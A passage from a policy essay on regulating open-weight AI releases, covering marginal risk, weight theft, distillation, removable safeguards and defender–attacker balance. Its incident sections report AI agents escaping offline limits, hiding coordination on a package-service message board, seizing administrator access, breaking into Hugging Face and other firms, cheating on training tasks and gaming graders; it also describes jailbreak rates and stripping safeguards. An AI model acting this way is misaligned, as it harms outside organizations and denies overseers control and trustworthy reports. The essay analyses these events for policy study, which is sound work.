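1. The release would make catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties, much easier than it already is with closed models and other available tools.
2. Blocking the release would meaningfully reduce the danger, and wouldn't just send people to another country or another website.

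As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he thought one eventually would.

The second condition is useful because a ban that changes nothing still has drawbacks. But the demand for clear evidence is a problem. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a one-in-five chance that a model would make a mass-casualty attack much easier. Buytaert's test would require the regulator to allow publication, while MIRI's, which requires confidence that a model won't cause significant harm, would require it to refuse. Evidence about a new model will often be this unclear, so the burden of proof may decide more cases than the wording of the test. Buytaert's comparison with existing tools also has a weakness, because each permitted release becomes part of the baseline and makes the next one look less dangerous.

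Brooks wants a similar presumption in favor of openness but would accept more requirements before release. He writes that the law could, if necessary, require frontier developers to obtain an outside evaluation, share the findings with government and document why they decided to publish. The developer would still make the final decision. This is a kind of release rule, and it is quite close to Anthropic's proposal except when a model fails the test.

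### Who profits from the rules

Anthropic sells access to closed models, and every good open-weight model competes with it. In October 2025, David Sacks accused the company of seeking "regulatory capture", according to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. He thinks it uses fear of AI to obtain rules that only large companies can easily follow. The accusation resurfaced in July, when OpenAI and Google added their names to the industry letter and Anthropic still refused to sign. According to The Next Web, the investor Bill Gurley said that open weights compete with Anthropic's business strategy. The company also has a more direct grievance, since the White House accuses Moonshot of building K3 by copying Fable.

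Mike Masnick, in Techdirt (2026), looks for the motive behind Amodei's proposals in their details. He argues that if mandatory tests catch dangerous models however developers built them, a crackdown on distillation adds no safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. He also expects legally required tests to become paperwork that small developers can't afford.

Amodei acknowledges that banning Chinese open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition but says this has never been his aim. He defends the measures against distillation as a way to keep China from getting around chip controls and coming within months of the American frontier. This partly answers Masnick, because testing can reveal that a public model is dangerous but can't stop a hostile government from using distillation to strengthen its own models. But the measures against distillation would also protect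 Anthropic's sales.

Amodei also said in August that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow down frontier companies and favor smaller ones, for example by exempting companies below a certain revenue or models below the frontier. These exemptions address the complaint about startups but do much less for a developer that wants to publish a frontier model, because the developer must pass a test without the filters and monitoring its closed competitors rely on. Similarly, Brooks argues that liability and export controls are easier to comply with for a company that keeps custody of its model.

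The letter's backers also have commercial interests. Nvidia, which organized it, sells more chips when there are more models, and many of the signatories host open-weight models or build products on them. OpenAI signed too, although Dean Ball, who now works there, warned after K3's launch that open weights discourage investment in frontier models, a claim Stout disputes.

Anthropic's proposals could be self-serving and also correct, and the details of a testing law would show fairly quickly whom it favored. If the government paid for the tests and had to finish them by a deadline, large companies would lose much of the advantage they get from compliance costs. Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. But opening a restaurant doesn't cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the AI industry had few competitors at the frontier before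 anyone regulated it.

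## Whether harm stays inside the developer before release

Supporters of a strict release rule treat training as a local activity that a developer can stop. METR questioned this in early 2025, though its examples were mostly hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that models they were testing had broken into other organizations' computers. A model's abilities can also leave the company without a decision to publish, if someone steals the weights or a competitor distills the model through ordinary accounts.

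### From OpenAI's training runs to the attack on Hugging Face

The models in these incidents worked as agents, meaning they used a computer to carry out a task in many steps. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to train several research models that it did not plan to release. For many of the tasks, it intended the agents to work alone and offline. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways around both restrictions. They saved notes on an internal service that supplied software packages, and other agents read them there, using the service as a message board.

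OpenAI had accidentally set some tasks that no agent could complete offline. On May 8, for example, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents it couldn't open, and it tried to reach the internet through the package service. That attempt failed, but by May 26 other agents had succeeded.

According to OpenAI's August technical report, some of this activity, including some during training, had already reached another company's servers. On May 13, an agent in a training run searched Hugging Face for a file, using an access token that one of the site's users had left exposed online. On May 26, agents in a different research run used six exposed tokens to create a repository on the site and set up an internet relay there. OpenAI reported no serious damage and found no evidence linking the May 26 activity to the later attack.

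OpenAI missed several warnings. An internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue. On July 4 the package service failed under the agents' heavy use. Security staff rebuilt it after discovering that agents had gained administrator powers over it. The rebuild also erased the message board, though the people leading the response did not yet know how significant the board was. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

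One of those tests was ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI runs it with some safeguards switched off to find out the most a model can do. By July 8, agents had internet access again and had rebuilt the message board. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents looked for the answers on other companies' systems.

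Between July 11 and 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one, obtained passwords and access keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent copied some rows of a private dataset into a public one. The agents relayed part of the attack through an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. By July 28, OpenAI (2026) had counted four accounts on four other services that the agents used during the incident.

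An internal-only research model did most of this, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. A release rule would never have applied to the internal model, and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5.6 Sol as a commercial product.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. When it announced the attack on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it did not know which model was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's investigators found the agents' activity only after an internal alert on July 19. They connected it to Hugging Face on July 20, and OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

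### What OpenAI could still undo

A developer can stop a model it controls, but only if somebody notices in time. OpenAI acted quickly once it understood the problem, and responders began stopping the test less than six hours after the alert on July 19. But agents had first got onto the internet through the package service 54 days earlier, and OpenAI could still have prevented the break-in two weeks after the June 27 warning.

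By July 23, OpenAI had shut down its work with that family of models and locked away the weights. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. It encrypted the weights, moved them to restricted storage and removed the copies it found elsewhere. It didn't find and shut down one more saved version from the same family until July 29, six days after the first shutdown. OpenAI controlled the systems it had to search, but nobody could carry out such a search for published weights.

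Quarantining the model ended the danger from it but didn't undo the damage it had already done to Hugging Face. The company could replace stolen passwords and rebuild servers, and it found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or software packages. But it couldn't make the downloaded code private again, and anyone could have copied the private rows while they were public.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation. A company can therefore face an inquiry over an internal test even where no AI law requires a check before release.

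### How much of the problem began in training

The break-in took place during an evaluation, but training probably made it more likely. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that, as the run went on, agents more often searched for hidden files, probed the systems around them, and sent each other unauthorized messages. Some received high scores for work completed by cheating, which reinforces the behavior.

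An experiment described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) supports this explanation. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training tasks that made cheating possible. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox and attacked pretend outside companies. Both the same model before that training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. A regulator who examined only the tests would miss a large part of the cause.

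Anthropic also provides the best example of training being reversed. In February it noticed that its model Mythos Preview was learning to tailor its output to the scoring system, for instance by adding notes to an imaginary reviewer. It discarded three days of training by going back to an earlier saved copy, and changed the tasks. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone outside the company was affected. Supporters of a strict release rule have this kind of correction in mind when they say training can be undone. It works as long as the bad behavior stays in the sandbox until someone notices it.

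OpenAI's later tests suggest that fairly ordinary precautions would have helped. When the company ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made both estimates after it knew what to look for, so they may overstate how much the precautions would have helped. Still, they support requiring monitoring during training and testing more than they support banning large training runs.

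### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start checking its own records on July 23. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the runs led to break-ins at three outside organizations. The earliest dated from April, about three months before anyone noticed.

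All three incidents happened in evaluations, not in training. The models were doing hacking exercises against fictional targets in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access. They did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, so they did not have to break out of the environment to get online.

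In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real computers. One belonged to a security company, and the model used passwords stolen from the company to get further into its systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

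Anthropic halted its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began, identified all three incidents by the next day, and tried to contact the three organizations on July 27. The two it reached had not noticed anything. It published its findings on July 30, while still trying to reach the third.

In July the company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but by the end of August it was describing both. It thought the models might have interpreted evidence in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and it said they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Better containment would fix a badly sealed test environment, but a reckless model would still be reckless when customers used it or people downloaded its weights.

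Both companies say the safeguards on their public products would have blocked or flagged much of this behavior. That is reassuring about hosted models, but downloaded models run without the developer's filters and monitoring, much as these models did in the tests.

### When the safety test causes the harm

A strict release rule could lead to more of these tests. Companies run them to find out what a model can do before they sell it, and regulators would presumably want the same information before allowing publication. Regulators would also want outsiders to run some of the tests, which adds places where something can go wrong. On August 4, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

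Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a testing program of 10,000 runs would have a 19 percent chance of causing at least one incident. The rate should fall now that Anthropic asks outside testers to seal and check their sandboxes, state clearly what is off limits and monitor runs as they happen, but it might rise again as models improve. Either way, a law that requires dangerous tests should include rules for containing them.

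These incidents give little reason to relax a release rule. In the two-period example used earlier, a model brings a benefit of 7 in each period and has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, and waiting one period before publishing is worth 6.65. Suppose testing also carries an expected harm of *c* to outsiders. If the developer tests the model whether or not it then waits, *c* lowers the value of both choices equally, and waiting is still better. However, the model is not worth building if *c* and the cost of training together exceed 6.65. Harm before release is therefore mainly an argument for controls on training and testing, in addition to any check on publication.

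### Theft of the weights

In 2024 the research organization RAND set out five levels of security for weights in its report *Securing AI Model Weights*, each defined by the attackers it should stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for easy targets.
3. Criminal gangs and dishonest insiders.
4. Routine operations by the most capable government hackers.
5. Those governments' highest-priority operations.

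AI has since changed what attackers at each level can do. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws, moved through two companies' networks and passed on what they learned, all without human direction. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to have similar abilities soon. Security that would have stopped a criminal gang in 2024 may no longer stop one that uses capable AI agents.

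Anthropic reports that it began a company-wide security effort in April, partly because it thought Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This account comes from the company itself, which describes the measures it took but not which attackers it could now withstand.

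Blocking outgoing traffic helps protect model weights because the files are so large. At 100 megabits per second, an ordinary office connection, Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would take about 35 hours to transfer. A thief who had to stay below 1 megabit per second to avoid setting off an alarm would need more than 144 days. A password or a description of a training method is small enough to get out almost instantly even at that speed.

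In July, however, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including some that belonged to its security monitoring tool. In a separate run on the same day, another internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. An outside attacker could also exploit key material left behind in this way.

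#### Leaks, and thefts that nobody announces

The best-known leak of model weights was that of Meta's LLaMA. About a week after Meta began offering the weights to researchers in February 2023, someone posted them for anyone to download. The leak didn't require breaking into Meta, because many people outside the company already had copies.

It is harder to establish whether anyone has stolen the weights of a recent frontier model. Anthropic's August statement describes theft as a risk and does not report that any has occurred. But the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that no theft has happened. The organizations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed, even though the models used basic techniques and made no special effort to hide, and a professional thief would be much more careful.

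A company that discovers its model weights were stolen might not have to disclose it. Under California's SB 53, stolen weights count as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. To learn how often thefts happen, a government would need to impose a broader reporting duty, though it could keep the reports confidential.

#### How theft compares with publication

Publication makes the weights available to a would-be thief and to everyone the thief might have passed them to, so in terms of how many people hold the weights, it can't be safer than theft. But publication also lets defenders and researchers use the model, and lets everyone know what attackers now have. Theft brings neither benefit, and if it goes unnoticed, the victims of later attacks won't know what the attackers are using.

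A thief's motives affect how far the weights spread. A government that stole the weights would probably keep them secret, since publishing them would reveal the break-in and give the model to its rivals. A criminal might sell copies to several buyers, each of whom could resell them. An angry employee or an activist might post the weights online, which would have the same effect as the developer publishing them.

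Secrets also become harder to keep as more people share them. If each person with access has an independent chance *q* of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 2 percent, the chance of a leak is 2 percent with one person, 64 percent with 50 and 98 percent with 200. This helps explain why LLaMA leaked so quickly, and why a spy agency that limits access to a few specialists might keep stolen weights private for years.

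If a developer has a 5 percent chance each year of having its weights stolen, and there is a 10 percent chance that a thief lets them become public, then the annual chance that theft makes them public is 0.5 percent. These numbers are guesses, but the true ones would have to be far higher for a closed model to be as widely exposed as a published one. The larger concern about theft is that a single hostile government gets the model, which a release rule would not prevent.

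### Distillation: copying without the weights

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a competitor copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything from the developer's computers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The company objects to competitors distilling its models through fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms.

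Distillation makes only a partial copy of a model. Anthropic says three Chinese companies collected 16 million exchanges. At 1,000 tokens each, these would come to 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1 percent of the text in Kimi K2's main training run. A company still has to pretrain a capable model of its own. Distillation is more useful in post-training, where a fairly small number of good examples can teach a model to reason through a problem or use software.

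The questions can be hard to tell apart from normal use. Anthropic later accused the Chinese company Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Spread evenly over the three months, that is about 13 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy customer might have. Few accounts would look suspicious alone, so a developer would have to notice patterns across thousands of them.

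#### The accusations of 2026 and the replies

American companies made the year's first accusations. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect answers from its models. Anthropic made its claims about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax the same month. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the claims.

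The government took up the complaint in April. Michael Kratsios of the White House warned that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, and that the campaigns can also remove safeguards (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). He made his accusation against Moonshot over Kimi K3 in July.

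On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory naming Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused in February. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies traced the campaigns back to 2024. CyberScoop quotes a passage in which the agencies went further than the US companies had and called distillation the core of the Chinese firms' strategy.

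China's Ministry of Commerce has rejected the charges twice. In July it said they had no factual or legal basis, accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures, Baptista reported for Reuters. The ministry denied any copying but also argued that companies in both countries commonly distill models, according to the summary in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The day after the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a normal technical and commercial matter and accused Washington of politicizing it, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

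The two sides agree that distillation is common, so the ministry's point about industry practice doesn't address the charge of fraudulent accounts. The American case is also incomplete, because Anthropic can count accounts and exchanges on its own servers but can't tell from those counts how much of a competitor's ability came from Claude. Even if a competitor's developers copied from Fable, their model could be nearly as good mainly because they are skilled.

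#### What distillation means for a release rule

Outsiders can't distill a model that stays in internal use, because distillation requires access to the model's answers. It becomes possible when the developer starts selling hosted access, which a rule that applied only to published weights would not cover. A competitor could then copy part of a closed model's ability and publish the result as an open-weight model, even if the law had forbidden the original developer to publish.

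Distillation, though, copies only what appears in a model's answers. If a hosted model reliably refuses to help with biological weapons, its answers give a competitor little training data on the subject. Stolen weights may still contain that knowledge, and a thief can fine-tune the refusals away. A developer can also close fraudulent accounts partway through a distillation campaign, but it cannot stop someone who has already stolen the weights from using them.

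## How much risk publishing the weights adds

Nobody can recall published weights, but how much publishing them raises the risk of serious harm depends on what attackers could do anyway. If a competitor publishes an equally good model two months later, the first release gave attackers those capabilities only two months sooner, even though its weights stay online for good. The case for a strict release rule therefore depends on how much publication raises the risk and for how long.

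### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm if the developer publishes the weights minus the expected harm if it doesn't. Only one of these will happen, so an evaluator has to estimate the other, and the choice of baseline can completely change the result.

Suppose a regulator expects 100 serious cyberattacks a year in a world without AI, 108 with the open-weight models already online, and 112 when it also counts misuse of hosted models. If a developer publishes a new model, the regulator expects 115. That is 15 more attacks than in a world without AI, 7 more than with the existing open-weight models alone, and 3 more than with all the models people can already use. If an equally capable model will be online in two months anyway, the release adds 3 attacks a year for only two months, or half an attack in total.

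All of these numbers are correct. A government planning its defense spending needs the figure of 15. The figure of half an attack is a better guide to this one release, if the forecast about the competitor is right. A developer that wants to publish has an incentive to prefer the smallest number.

Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, write in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a release adds very little risk if it only copies abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. They admit that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

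A hosted model is harder to misuse than an open model with the same ability. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time in simulated attacks. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product, and people do sometimes get around hosted safeguards. But an evaluator who compares only the ability of an open model and a closed one will underestimate the risk that publication adds.

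### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Closed models' lead over open ones gives defenders time to prepare. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured their lead in hacking in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

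The four-month gap comes from 70 short tasks, which range from work a data analyst could do to work that usually needs an expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well on them as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. The seven-month gap comes from cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

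AISI trusts the ranges less because it has only a few of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

Epoch AI has published several estimates since. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks at GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, using an index that combines cyber tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects results for other abilities, including a test of whether models can interpret photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

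| Ability | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, various tests | Models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Hacking, whole attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months | AISI, July 2026 |
| Hacking, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry, October 2026 |
| General ability, combined index | The best since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
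| Furniture assembly | Leading open-weight models | About 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |

Kimi K3 isn't in the table because the joint British and American evaluation compared it with other models without converting the result into months. One of the evaluation's tests used 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. According to The Decoder, K3 did better than GLM-5.2, so publishing it raised the level of hacking skill that anyone could download, though not to the level already available to paying customers of American companies.

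Open-weight models can also gain a single dangerous skill sooner than the average lag suggests. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so a lag of six or seven months puts it level with the closed models of January or February. But Fasano and colleagues compare it with Mythos Preview, from April, because both can build a complete, working attack on a piece of software without help. A government that had counted six or seven months from April would have expected an open-weight model with that skill in October or November, two or three months after GLM-5.3 came out.

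### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before publishing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it for misuse, partly to measure marginal risk directly. Its researchers compared the fine-tuned model's biological and hacking abilities with those of other open and closed models.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports some of the results, including those from a biology test of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers seldom write down. On that test, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3. Two open-weight models already online, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

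People can read these results in opposite ways, depending on the baseline. Anyone who wanted this kind of help could already download R1 or K2, so on this test gpt-oss added little. But it offered nearly the same knowledge as o3 to people OpenAI could not monitor or cut off. Compared with a few years earlier, these models together had made near-expert answers available to anyone with the hardware. OpenAI's researchers concluded that publishing gpt-oss could add some new biological capability, but not enough to reach the company's threshold for high capability.

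Even with a model that scores well on these tests, an attacker would still need materials, a laboratory and practice to build a weapon. But the study covered only what OpenAI's own team could get the model to do with the methods of 2025. The computer scientist David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that such tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

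AISI tested the open-weight models much less aggressively in its July evaluation. It didn't try to optimize them, so its results are closer to what an ordinary attacker would get than to the worst case. To compare the lag with the gpt-oss results, a regulator would need someone to fine-tune GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 the way OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss.

### How well built-in safeguards last

After publication, the only safeguards left are those in the weights, and most of them don't last. Concordia AI and Z.ai report that a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. Methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge tend to hide it instead, and a little further training can bring it back. Reviewers have also overestimated some safeguards because their tests were too easy.

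The safeguards of recent open-weight models barely slowed AISI down. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

Attackers don't need to know how to remove safeguards, because one skilled team can do it and upload the altered model for everyone else. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, write that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The difference between what a model will do with and without safeguards also grows with model size, according to Concordia AI and Z.ai, so an attacker gains more by removing them from a frontier model.

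Filtering the training data works better. If a model never learns something dangerous, an attacker has to teach it from scratch. In several experiments, models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning for far longer. Casper and colleagues describe a filter that used less than 1 percent of the computing needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole scientific field, and worst for narrow topics or general habits such as refusing harmful requests. It didn't work for gpt-oss, perhaps because of how OpenAI did it. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it or that it finds online.

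Hacking is harder to filter out than biology because the same knowledge helps people attack and defend software. A developer might therefore be able to publish a strong general model that knows little about pathogens, but would struggle to publish a strong programming model that can't hack. People can undo any safeguard with enough further training, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, so the realistic aim is to make doing so expensive.

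### What an open model as good as GPT-6.2 Astra might do

Open models are following closed ones that have become much better at hacking. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a company network that AISI built with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberate way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

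AISI ran the test with the models' cyber safeguards off, so the result doesn't show what OpenAI's customers can do. It is a better guide to what people could do with a published model, whose safeguards anyone can remove. If a developer published an equally capable model, it seems fair to infer that anyone able to run it could attack a network like Zero Energy for little more than the price of the computing, though AISI didn't test this. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, such a model would arrive between about April and July 2027, counting from the December test. That date is a rough guess, because AISI warned in July that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the big jumps closed models had made since April.

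The test was also easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The testing company Irregular examined the slightly older GPT-6 Astra against a range of targets, and its report *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found no successful attack on fully hardened ones. GPT-6 Astra solved all of Irregular's tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it scored only 52 percent at avoiding detection, the skill it would most need if a security team were watching, compared with Sol's 51 percent.

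### The cost of running the largest models

Concordia AI and Z.ai argue that misuse of the largest open-weight models will come mostly from well-funded groups, because running and fine-tuning them takes expertise and a lot of computing power. But criminals can rent the chips. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, the 64 chips Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost about $510 to $1,020 for 5 hours 18 minutes, which a criminal gang could easily afford. Setting up the cluster without attracting attention is probably harder than paying for it.

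Other open-weight models are much cheaper. AISI estimated that a long run on one of its cyber ranges, using 100 million tokens, cost $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are the developers' list prices, and an attacker who wanted to avoid the developer's servers might pay more. V4-Pro was also weaker at hacking, and did worse on The Last Ones than even the mid-range Claude Sonnet 4.5.

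The hardware needed to run a model with given abilities also becomes easier to get over time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. The size of a model like K3 limits how many people can misuse it at first, but if that pattern holds, a smaller model with similar abilities will run on a home computer about a year later.

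### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Publishing weights also helps defenders, and the best example so far is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the July attack. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's complaint that hosted models' guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thinks that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

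A little arithmetic shows how much the defenders have to gain. Suppose publication raises the number of attempted attacks by a share *a* and, by helping defenders, lowers each attempt's chance of success by a share *d*. If the damage per successful attack stays the same, total harm changes by a factor of:

(1 + *a*)(1 − *d*)

If attempts rise by a fraction *a* and defenders cut the success rate by a fraction *d*, harm falls only if *d* is larger than *a*/(1 + *a*). Defenders would have to cut the success rate by more than a third if attempts rose by 50 percent, and by more than half if attempts doubled.

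One reason defenders may fall short is that attackers can use a flaw after it has been repaired but before the repair reaches users. Mozilla, for example, publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser as code before users receive the update. In an Epoch AI experiment, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the fixes for six recent Firefox releases. The model worked out what each fix was for and built an attack that could steal files and passwords from someone who had only loaded a web page. Each attack cost about $1,000.

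Mozilla could shorten that delay by publishing code and updates together. Many organizations can't update so quickly, particularly when a program controls medical or industrial equipment. A head start helps them more than equal access does. Anthropic gave selected defenders Mythos Preview before similar models were widely available. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, but finding them doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes them.

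In late October, a wave of disclosures of critical flaws, which some called "Black October", led Lambert, a prominent commentator on open models, to reconsider the risk. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he sees the wave as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialize. But his best guess is that people are now working faster to patch the internet, and he reads reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system is working. The number of disclosures doesn't show whether attackers or defenders are ahead, because defenders also have to find a flaw before they can fix it.

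The balance probably differs between fields. Software companies can send a repair to millions of computers, so *d* could become large over time. Governments can't protect people from a new pathogen nearly as fast, so for biological weapons *d* may be close to zero for years. In that case, almost any rise in attempts makes publication harmful.

### Blocking one of several releases

Suppose a closed model is released with a dangerous ability, and three developers are on course to publish open-weight models with the same ability 5, 7 and 9 months later. If a regulator blocks only the first, attackers can download the second at month 7, so defenders have seven months to prepare instead of five, or 40 percent more. Blocking only the second or only the third gives defenders no extra time, because the first is already online.

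Blocking the first two releases delays the danger by four months. Blocking all three would delay it until somebody else publishes, steals or distills an equal model. If that happens at month 15, the three developers together have brought the danger forward by ten months, to month 5. Yet if each developer works out its own marginal risk by assuming that the other two will publish, the first finds two months and the others find none. These assessments could all be honest and correct, but they add up to only two of the ten months.

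A rule that covers all developers should therefore be credited with the full ten months of delay, while a rule that covers only one country's developers may achieve only two. If the first developer is American and the other two are Chinese, an American ban leads to a short delay, followed by the release of two Chinese models. Hedlin thinks this would make everyone less safe. He argues that the United States, with an estimated 75 percent of the world's computing capacity, is better placed to develop safeguards that people can't easily remove. He wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American companies that deliver open-weight models meeting set standards of performance and safety.

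Attackers will choose whichever capable model is easiest to misuse, so a well-protected model released at month 5 doesn't stop them from downloading a badly protected one at month 7. Better American models might well still win over businesses and researchers, and China's developers could copy their safeguards.

A two-month delay can also be worth more than it seems if it repeats. If the regulator blocks the first open release at each new level of ability, and the pattern stays the same, open-weight models will always be seven months behind instead of five. Whether this justifies going two months without the benefits of each release depends on how defenders use the time and how dangerous each new level is.

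### Does publication make loss of control more likely?

Most of the evidence so far concerns people who misuse a model. A model might also pursue goals that nobody intended and resist attempts to stop it, which researchers call loss of control. Concordia AI and Z.ai leave this out of their list of risks from open-weight release. They write that there is "no substantial evidence" that publishing weights makes this risk worse than selling access does, and promise to add it if such evidence appears. Z.ai publishes its own models' weights, so it has a stake in the answer.

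The incidents of 2026 support the view that publishing weights adds little risk. The models that broke into other companies' systems that spring and summer did so during tests by OpenAI and Anthropic, and the publication of weights played no part. Closed models also reach each new level of ability first, so any danger that depends on ability should appear first in closed models.

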